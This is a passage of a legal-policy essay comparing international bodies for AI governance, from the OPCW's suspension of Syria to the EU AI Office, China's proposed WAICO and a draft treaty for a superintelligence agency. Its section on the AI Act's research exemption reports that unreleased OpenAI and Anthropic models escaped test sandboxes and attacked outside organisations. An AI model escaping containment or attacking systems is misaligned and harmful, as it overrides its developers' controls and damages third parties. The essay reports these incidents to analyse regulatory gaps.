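The Convention does not allow members to expel a state, but Article XII expressly allows the Conference to restrict or suspend a state's rights, on the Council's recommendation, when the state has not met the Council's request in time. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. No member had lost these rights before. Opponents complained that the sponsors had read too much into the 2020 decision and bypassed the Council.

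Syria's suspension might stand even if a court held that the 2018 decision was ultra vires, although Russia treats the suspension as a product of that decision, which it considers unlawful. Legally, Syria lost its rights because it had ignored the Council's request, and the Council may act on concerns about compliance whoever raises them. The Council could have made much the same request using the findings of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, though without the team's report it would have been harder to win the votes.

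### Syria after Assad

The penalty had little visible effect on the government of Bashar al-Assad, which fell in December 2024. The new authorities promised to meet Syria's obligations. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from Assad's time, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that a Syrian official said some of the munitions resembled those used in the gas attacks. The finds confirm the suspicion that Syria's original declaration was false, but they do not prove who carried out each attack.

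The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 and approved plans to destroy some of the weapons at a site north of Damascus. By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria has also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to the Syrian state news agency's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

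The team's findings may now be useful in court. The 2018 decision requires the Secretariat to preserve its information and share it with UN investigators who are preparing criminal cases. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, warns Syrian prosecutors not to bring chemical weapons charges without a specific incident and evidence. The team's reports identify specific incidents, but their findings rest on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction normally needs, and the team did not establish who gave the orders.

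None of this has changed Russia's legal position. Just after the 2018 vote, its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, compared the OPCW to the Titanic and said Russia might leave, according to NDTV. Russia stayed, and in November 2025 it repeated that it did not recognise attribution in the OPCW as legitimate (Russian Federation, 2025).

### Naming those behind a training run

Suppose the thirty-member AI agency has a mandate to detect prohibited training runs. It detects one and wants to name the state and the company behind it. If the treaty bans members from allowing such runs and requires an organ to review compliance, the agency can defend naming the state much as the OPCW can. If the treaty provides only for detection, the state can reply that the agency's job ends once it has shown that a run took place, just as the Fact-Finding Mission's job ended once it had established whether chemical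 weapons were used.

The company is not a party to the treaty, so a power to review members' compliance applies to it only indirectly. But the agency could hardly show that a government had failed to control a company without naming it. The agency could limit its report to who owned the data centre, who rented the chips and when, and leave its governing board to decide whether the state had broken the treaty.

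For an AI agency, a lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal authority. A chemical attack leaves wounded people, contaminated soil and pieces of metal, often in places the attacker does not control. From outside a data centre, the agency might detect little more than heat and electricity use, which point to the building's owner rather than the customer who rented the chips. A clause requiring the agency to identify those responsible would settle the argument about its powers, but the agency would still need the owner's customer records.

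## AI bodies with no legal personality of their own

The World AI Cooperation Organization has a founding agreement, but governments have organised much of their other work on AI without one. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, and ten governments or groups of governments run a network of testing institutes. The European Union (EU) has its AI Office, which is not a legal person, but the European Commission can already use it to demand records from companies that train large AI models. Writers on AI also often cite the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and has no founding treaty. Its staff work for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries.

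| Arrangement | Who signs contracts and employs staff | Who holds confidential data | Who answers for mistakes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | The UN | The UN Secretariat | The UN, which has immunity in national courts | Nothing |
| Network of institutes | Each institute or its government | Each institute, under its own country's law | Each government, usually in its own courts | Nothing |
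| FATF | The OECD | The OECD's staff and the governments taking part | Hardly anyone, since the OECD has immunity | Nothing by law, but its lists put heavy pressure on countries |
| EU AI Office | The EU, through the Commission | The Commission | The EU, in its own courts | Information, access to models and corrective measures, backed by fines |

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325) created both bodies "within the United Nations". The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes one report a year on existing research.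 The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may not cover military AI.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. The resolution set the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each ends with a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs.

Both bodies act within the UN's legal personality, as subsidiary organs do, so the panel cannot rent an office or commission a test unless the Secretariat signs the contract. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary donations, which the UN must make public.

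Panel members probably count as UN "experts on mission", who have immunity for what they say and write in that role. In 1999 the International Court of Justice upheld this immunity for a UN rapporteur whom Malaysian companies were suing over a magazine interview. It added that anyone seeking compensation for such an act had to claim it from the UN rather than through national courts. An AI company that the panel wrongly described as unsafe would have to do the same.

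The panel cannot require a company or government to give it data, so it depends on what others publish or volunteer. Its future is also uncertain, because the Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies in its 2027–28 session.

### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

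The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used phrases such as "we plan" and "we intend" in its mission statement, and promised cooperation only "in line with our mandates". Officials choose such words to avoid creating legal obligations. Each institute hires its own staff and signs its own agreements with AI companies. Britain's institute belongs to a government ministry, and the EU takes part through its AI Office.

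The network finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Nobody has to follow it, but agreed methods help when ten institutes want to compare results.

Sharing confidential results is harder. An institute that tests an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer normally needs permission to share the results with the other nine. The network cannot sign a confidentiality agreement for all ten because it is not a legal person. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as chemical weapons data and ways around a model's safeguards.

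The network's change of name shows how quickly an informal body can change direction. Its members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* called this a "re-focus". Britain became coordinator at the same time. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, by contrast, had to amend its convention to become the International Maritime Organization. Members adopted the amendment in 1975, and it took effect in 1982. That delay also protected the organisation, since a few officials could not change its purpose at one meeting.

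### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 leaders and the president of the European Commission set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at a summit in Paris in July 1989. It published forty recommendations on money laundering the following April. It now has about forty members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards. Ministers approve the FATF's mandate, which states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. FATF members pay for the secretariat through the OECD, which employs the staff and has its own treaty and immunities.

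Teams of experts from member governments and the secretariat assess each country's laws and how well it enforces them. They receive confidential material, which the FATF's procedures therefore require them to keep secret. The members then publish a "grey list" of countries with weak controls that have agreed to improve them. They also publish a shorter "black list" of countries against which they want others to take protective measures.

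A country has no legal duty to the FATF to act on a listing. But banks and regulators treat listed countries as risky. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Pakistan carried out 34 agreed actions between 2018 and 2022 to get off the list. Thailand faced similar pressure after its unfavourable safety audit.

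Having no treaty also lets the FATF take up new subjects quickly. Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added recommendations on the financing of terrorism. Nobody could object that this was ultra vires, because no constituent instrument limited what members could discuss or recommend. The IAEA's talks on wider inspections were far slower, though the IAEA, unlike the FATF, wanted states to accept binding duties.

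The same informality leaves a listed country with little protection. It cannot challenge the listing in court, and many listed countries were not FATF members and had no vote. A bank that loses business may be able to challenge its own regulator's measures in a national court, but it has no realistic way to challenge the list.

Robert Trager and colleagues cited the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in a 2023 proposal to certify how well countries regulate AI. A task force for AI could review national regulators and publish a list of the weakest. It would need members that control something valuable, such as advanced chips or large markets. It would be much less useful against those members, as the FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country.

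### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has strong powers but is not a legal person. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made it part of the Commission department for digital policy. Its officials are Commission staff, and an EU spending programme covers its operating costs. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every reference to the AI Office in the EU's AI Act means the Commission. Contracts made for the Office bind the EU itself, which has had express legal personality since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009.

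Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Its main powers are in three articles.

- **Article 91:** it can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It may ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.
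- **Article 93:** it can request a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission also gets outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and from whistleblowers, who can report through a confidential channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation.

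The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". In June, after the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, the company agreed to provide it. The Commission could not yet impose such a fine at that time.

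Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The first claim seems to conflict with Article 93, which expressly mentions restriction and withdrawal. But he is right that the penalty for ignoring a request to restrict or withdraw a model is a fine. He also notes that a restricted model might remain available on the internet. None of the three articles lets officials enter a data centre, a power the imaginary AI agency would want.

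A company harmed by the AI Office would be in a better position than the creditors of the International Tin Council. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. The EU's treaties make the EU liable for damage its staff cause in their work, and a developer whose model leaked could sue in the EU's courts. The developer would still have to prove a sufficiently serious breach, but it would not have to pursue 27 member states for compensation. Those courts can also cancel or reduce a fine.

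Separate legal personality might have weakened the AI Office. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice held that the institutions could not delegate wide discretion to a separate body. The court relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it upheld the EU securities regulator's powers, which legislation closely limited. Deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to withdraw takes considerable judgment, so legislators had a good reason to leave that decision to the Commission.

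The disadvantage is that the AI Office is not independent of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry. The 2024 decision also tasks the Office with supporting the "accelerated development" of trustworthy AI. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. The Commission will have such threats in mind when it deals with American AI companies. A separate regulator would face the same threats but would not be responsible for the trade talks.

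Few other bodies could copy the AI Office, because its powers come from the EU, which can make law that binds companies directly. The UN also has legal personality, but the General Assembly cannot fine a company, so it could not give its scientific panel that power.

### The research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission would soon be able to fine companies under the AI Act, but it was unclear whether the Act covered these tests.

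Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 changed other parts of Article 2 but not this paragraph.

Several lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. One objection is that the models had left the test environment when they attacked real systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, which suggests a planned test, so an accidental escape does not fit the definition well.

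The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions, which require a company to supply the model for distribution or use on the EU market. The Act's preamble gives the Commission's view some support, because it excludes purely internal uses of a company's own model only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

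A better argument rests on the duty to assess risks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's "development", sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the exemption covered everything a company did before release. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, so it does not cover a model that never goes on sale.

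Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain soon how it interprets the Act. He thinks the Commission's plan to assess each incident separately is too uncertain, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

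The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. It was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), and by early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the replies.

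A separate European AI agency with its own legal personality would have the same difficulty, because the exemption limits what the Act covers, whoever enforces it. An AI treaty that applied only to released models would also not cover the stage when both incidents occurred.

### The case for starting informally

Erdélyi and Goldsmith, drawing on earlier research into international organisations, describe six trade-offs between formal and informal bodies and apply each one to AI.

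| A formal body offers | An informal body offers | Their assessment for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | Flexible cooperation | Violations will be hard to detect, which favours binding rules, but states do not yet understand the problems well enough to write them |
| Central authority | National control | Strong oversight will probably become indispensable, but states will resist it where AI affects national security |
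| Shared control of information | Close control of information | States will be cautious about sharing until they agree on binding rules |
| Lower costs in the long run | Lower costs at the start | Regulation is urgent, and an informal body is quicker to set up |
| A large administration | A minimal one | A small staff is enough until there are binding rules to administer |
| Better handling of routine problems | Better handling of uncertainty | AI is too new and unpredictable for routine procedures |

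One proposal is for an informal body that issues guidelines and standards and might become more formal later. Its precedents include the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began as a loose arrangement and grew into the World Trade Organization. That took from 1948 to 1995, which is discouragingly slow for AI. Another precedent is the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials and works alongside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

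Their reasoning supports formality more than their recommendation suggests. They expect that AI will eventually need strong collective oversight, and they recommend starting informally largely because they thought in 2020 that governments would not agree to more.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, reached a similar position in *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. It proposed arrangements lighter than an international AI agency, including the scientific panel and policy dialogue that the General Assembly later set up, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend creating an agency at that stage, but said states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It set no threshold for creating one, so a government that opposes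 an agency can always say that the risks are not yet serious enough.

The record supports the claim that informal arrangements are fast. The FATF wrote its first standards in nine months, and the decision creating the AI Office took effect within four weeks. Whether they last seems to depend on who needs them. The FATF survived thirty years of temporary mandates because finance ministries found it useful, and ministers made its mandate open-ended in 2019. The Global Partnership on AI, which Erdélyi and Goldsmith considered a possible lead body, merged its work into the OECD's after four years.

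Thirty governments could agree on safety tests, review each other's regulators and publish a list of the weakest without creating a legal person, but it would be harder to set up an independent joint team to test unreleased models. The team's members would normally remain employees of their own governments, which could recall them or press them for a company's secrets. An existing organisation could employ the team instead, as the OECD does for the FATF, but the team would then depend on that organisation's budget and rules. An American developer might let British officials test a model under a contract with Britain, but it would have less reason to admit officials from thirty governments if no single body had promised to keep its secrets or compensate it for a leak.

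## The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement

A joint team of AI testers would need one employer that could sign contracts and promise to keep secrets. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, could in principle be that employer, because its treaty provides for members, a secretariat and its own budget. But the treaty gives WAICO hardly any authority over governments or companies, and may not expressly make it a legal person.

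### Signature and ratification

Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal for the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. By 9 November, the organization had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman (Cao and Sun (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

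SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists the first 37 states in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes.

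Under Article 15, the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The Russian government accepted it on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). No third state seems to have followed by early December, so the agreement was probably still one ratification short.

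WAICO did not yet legally exist when President Xi Jinping announced at the July conference that it had come into being, because its treaty requires ratification as well as signature. Until the agreement takes effect, WAICO has no Council to vote and cannot own property or hold rights. A signatory that never ratifies will not have to pay contributions.

### Legal status

This account of the agreement's articles relies on a summary by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean. He mentions no clause on legal personality, immunities or implied powers. Sun and Zhou (2026) also mention none when they list what the agreement covers in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, but their list is not exhaustive.

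According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement specifies that WAICO is "an independent intergovernmental international organization". This phrase describes what kind of body WAICO is but does not state that it can hold rights and duties in its own name, as a personality clause would. The New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded, also has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its headquarters agreement with China states that the bank "has international legal personality" and that the agreement will settle its status, immunities and privileges (New Development Bank, 2022). WAICO could sign a similar agreement.

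Even without a clause granting legal personality, WAICO would probably be a legal person among its members once the agreement takes effect. It would have a decision-making organ and its own money, and one of its functions is to cooperate with other international organisations, which would be difficult unless it could deal with them in its own name. Its claim to legal personality towards non-members would be weaker than the UN's was in 1949, because it could start with three members, and even 38 would be about a fifth of the UN's current membership. The United States could reasonably decline to treat it as a legal person.

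Immunity is a more practical concern for the staff. WAICO is not a UN specialised agency, so the 1947 convention on those agencies' privileges and immunities does not protect it. The founding agreement, a headquarters agreement or Chinese law would have to protect its employees in Shanghai. Otherwise they would depend on the host government's goodwill, which would make it harder for them to publish anything that embarrassed a Chinese company.

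### Purposes and functions

Article 2 sets out four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand international cooperation in a fair environment, to narrow the gap in AI access between countries, and to address AI's risks collectively. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions.

| Function in Article 3 | Kind of work | Could it bind members? |
|---|---|---|
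| Match supply and demand among members | Coordination | No, though buyers and sellers may sign contracts |
| Strengthen cooperation on building AI capacity | Coordination | No |
| Align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards | Coordination and perhaps rule-making | Possibly, if members agreed to give the rules binding force |
| Cooperate on science and open-source AI | Coordination | No, apart from agreements on particular projects |
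| Promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work | Coordination | No |
| Cooperate with other international organisations | External relations | An agreement could bind WAICO, but not each member |

These functions do not include inspection, licensing or sanctions. WAICO could teach officials how to test a model, and could probably test one itself if a developer invited it, but it could not demand access. Its purpose of addressing AI's risks does not give it such powers, because every method in Article 3 relies on cooperation.

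The civilian limit might cause more disputes than expected, because the same model can help both a hospital and an army. If the Council wanted to discuss a model's usefulness for cyberattacks, a member could object that the subject was military. The Council could reply that criminals also attack hospitals and banks, but it would have to keep to the civilian side of the problem.

Only the third function looks like regulation, and accounts differ on how important it will be. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Sun and Zhou's three priorities for the organisation are building AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. They mention policy consensus but not technical standards.

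### Whether the Council could issue binding principles

Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce hard law, in the form of "legally binding principles and guidelines", without needing a treaty. The founding agreement gives this view some support. Article 6 makes the Council the decision-making body, Article 7 lets it decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and aligning governance rules is an express function of the organization. Members might never achieve that alignment if they could ignore every common rule.

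But the Council's power to take decisions does not by itself let it make states change their laws. The Council can presumably bind members on internal matters such as the budget, because Article 9 lets it set their annual contributions. For rules on AI companies, however, Magliveras describes no procedure in WAICO's agreement like the one ICAO's Council uses to adopt standards, nor any duty on members to apply the Council's principles at home.

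An implied power to make binding rules would be hard to establish, because WAICO can align and promote by persuasion, so such rules are not obviously essential to its duties. The 1962 presumption of validity would help WAICO defend publishing a set of principles, which is an appropriate way to encourage common rules, but it would not oblige an outvoted member to enact those principles. Even if implied powers may add to members' obligations, as Rudolf Bernhardt holds, Magliveras would need to show that the listed functions required a power to make binding rules.

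The Chinese account of the treaty also counts against him. Sun and Zhou, writing for the state news agency Xinhua, describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development. That wording leaves room for constraints the Council considers necessary. A news report does not determine what a treaty means, but a government that objected to binding principles could fairly say the organisation's main sponsor had presented it as much looser.

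The Council could probably adopt principles and invite each member to accept them as binding. A state that formally accepted them would be bound by its own consent, as is a state that signs the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Magliveras is right that this would not require negotiating a new general treaty. It would still require each state's agreement, and the vote in Shanghai would not count as agreement by states that had voted against.

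He also imagines the UN's scientific panel drafting a legal instrument that uses WAICO's work as one of its main sources. The panel could not draft one under its present terms, which require its reports to be non-prescriptive. WAICO's principles could still go to the UN's Global Dialogue as a proposal.

### The Council's votes

Article 5 provides for a Council and a Secretariat, and the Council may set up subsidiary bodies. The Council elects its chair at an annual plenary session, taking equitable geographical distribution into account. Magliveras's summary does not detail the chair's powers, which he expects the rules of procedure to settle.

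Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. The Council first seeks consensus, and if that "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The table assumes one vote for each member and no abstentions.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
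| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras says that 13 votes would be needed in an organisation of 29, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 13 votes would fall just short. If abstentions do not count, 13 votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, and only eight would be needed if eight abstained.

He also warns that a WAICO of three members could take decisions with one vote in favour, which would defeat the purpose of setting up an international organisation. In fact, if two members attended, both would have to vote in favour unless one abstained. His wider concern is still sound, because if China and Russia are among the first three members and all three attend, those two can outvote the third once attempts at consensus have failed. The early members could also adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before most signatories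 had ratified. Members that joined later could change these decisions, but without consensus they would need two-thirds of the votes.

If all 38 founding members voted, 13 could block a decision. China would have no veto in such a vote and would need twelve other members to join it in blocking a proposal. Formal votes may be rare, because members try to reach consensus first.

### Money from members, donors and projects

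Article 9 bases annual contributions on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses to charge its members. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. A member may withdraw under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes.

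WAICO may also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council has to approve each contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes or functions. This condition would matter if an AI company gave money to WAICO while seeking customers through its matching service. But the Council would judge whether the gift met the condition, and its members might include the company's home government or customers.

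The most unusual funding source is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that WAICO may sell services. A body that sells services can also incur debts. If WAICO hired computing power for a project and could not pay, the supplier would ask the members for the money, as the International Tin Council's creditors did. The lack of a personality clause could therefore matter more for WAICO's business dealings than for its policy work, because a creditor could argue that the members had made the contract. Clauses on legal personality and on who pays WAICO's debts if it cannot would avoid much of that argument.

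### The dispute over China's influence

The Chinese government presents WAICO as a way to give poorer countries access to a technology that a few rich ones control. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, describes the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. According to BRICS Africa Channel, Xi told the 2026 conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country, but a symphony of ...". Chinese officials also say WAICO will support the UN rather than compete with it.

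*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes this case at the greatest length. It argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and influence over standards, and that without effective cooperation, developing countries may continue to supply data, buy products and follow rules made by others. The report calls for cooperation to build local data centres, language models and safety evaluation tools, and warns against creating new forms of technological dependency.

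Critics doubt that WAICO will avoid that dependency. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether its open structure will produce real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". SESEC works for European standards bodies, which have an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. Most members have limited technical capacity, and Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state has devised and, so far, carried out.

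Malaysia, a founding signatory, shows how both sides can be right. Yao cites a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and open-source models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as part of what the report calls a "sovereign" AI system. Malaysian engineers can adapt an open-source model and keep using it even if relations with China worsen. But they would still need new chips eventually, and moving software built around Chinese technical standards to another supplier could be expensive.

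Voting rules do little to limit this kind of influence. A member could vote against a Chinese proposal in the Council and still be able to afford only equipment that follows Chinese standards. WAICO could reduce the problem by matching buyers with suppliers from several countries and by choosing standards that any manufacturer can use. Article 10 opens membership to all states, subject to the Council's approval, so some of those suppliers could come from countries that have not yet joined, though Magliveras expects that several Western governments will never want to join.

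## Draft treaties and proposals for an AI safety agency

Researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone have drafted treaties for agencies with far more authority than WAICO, including the power to stop a company from training a model. None of these drafts has legal force, but they show how people design an AI agency when they start from its technical tasks. The drafts specify the permitted size of a training run to the nearest power of ten, but they don't say whether the agency would have the legal capacity to do ordinary things such as rent an office.

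*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The draft treaty bans the development of superintelligence and creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to check that states comply. Its drafters call the text illustrative, say they are "not well-versed in international law", and think governments would probably divide its contents among several treaties.

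### Organs but no capacity clause

Article III gives the ISIA three organs whose names come almost unchanged from the OPCW. Every member has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, and a Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat. The Executive Council has fifteen members, with seats reserved for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto. Most decisions need a simple majority and the quorum is ten, so six states could carry a vote if only ten attend.

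The drafters did not copy the paragraph of the Chemical Weapons Convention that gives the OPCW legal capacity, privileges and immunities, or the one that lets it make agreements with states. None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions legal personality, immunity or implied powers. The draft also does not specify how many ratifications would bring it into force, and one sentence of Article XII refers to an "AIAI", apparently another name for the same agency.

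The lack of a personality clause would probably cause few problems among members, because the ISIA should count as a legal person on either theory of where personality comes from. It has organs, a budget and inspectors, and it tests models at its own facilities.

The lack of immunity is more serious, because immunities depend on specific provisions. ISIA inspectors would work permanently inside data centres and read companies' training code. The agency would also hold the names of whistleblowers, whom Article X protects against their own governments. If police in a member state seized an inspector's laptop, the agency could complain that the state had broken its duty to protect the whistleblowers. If its staff and files had immunity, it could also object in that state's courts, perhaps before anyone read the names.

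### Training runs and pause orders

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The member state reports the run in advance, and the ISIA reviews and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless two-thirds of the Executive Council agree to an exemption |
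| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same exception |

These limits are low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same limits and explains them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit.

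For a run in the middle range, the ISIA must receive all the training code and supervised access to the data. If it does not respond within thirty days, the run may start. But it can extend that period any number of times, and a member's only remedy is to appeal to the Director-General or the Executive Council. The ISIA can ask for copies of the partly trained model during the run and of the finished model afterwards. Collecting these models would make the agency an attractive target for thieves.

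If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the ISIA can order a pause in "a training run or class of training runs" until the agency considers it safe to continue. Because the draft grants this power expressly, the agency would not have to show that the power was essential to its work. The clause does not specify which organ gives the order, what reasons the company must receive or how soon the order must be reviewed. The company is not a party to the treaty, so its government would have to enforce the pause. The draft provides no compensation for a mistaken pause, so the company would face the same difficulties as the Tin Council's creditors.

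"Worrisome" is a low standard, and the tests for applying it are immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. It also discusses an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. The ISIA could therefore order a pause on fairly weak evidence, and the company might then have no test to prove that resuming is safe.

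Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who favour a ban on very large training runs, think developers should have to provide affirmative evidence that their models are safe. A treaty can reasonably place that burden on developers. But if nobody knows how to produce the evidence, a pause that lasts until developers provide it amounts to a ban, and states should know that when they sign.

### Chips, researchers and inspections

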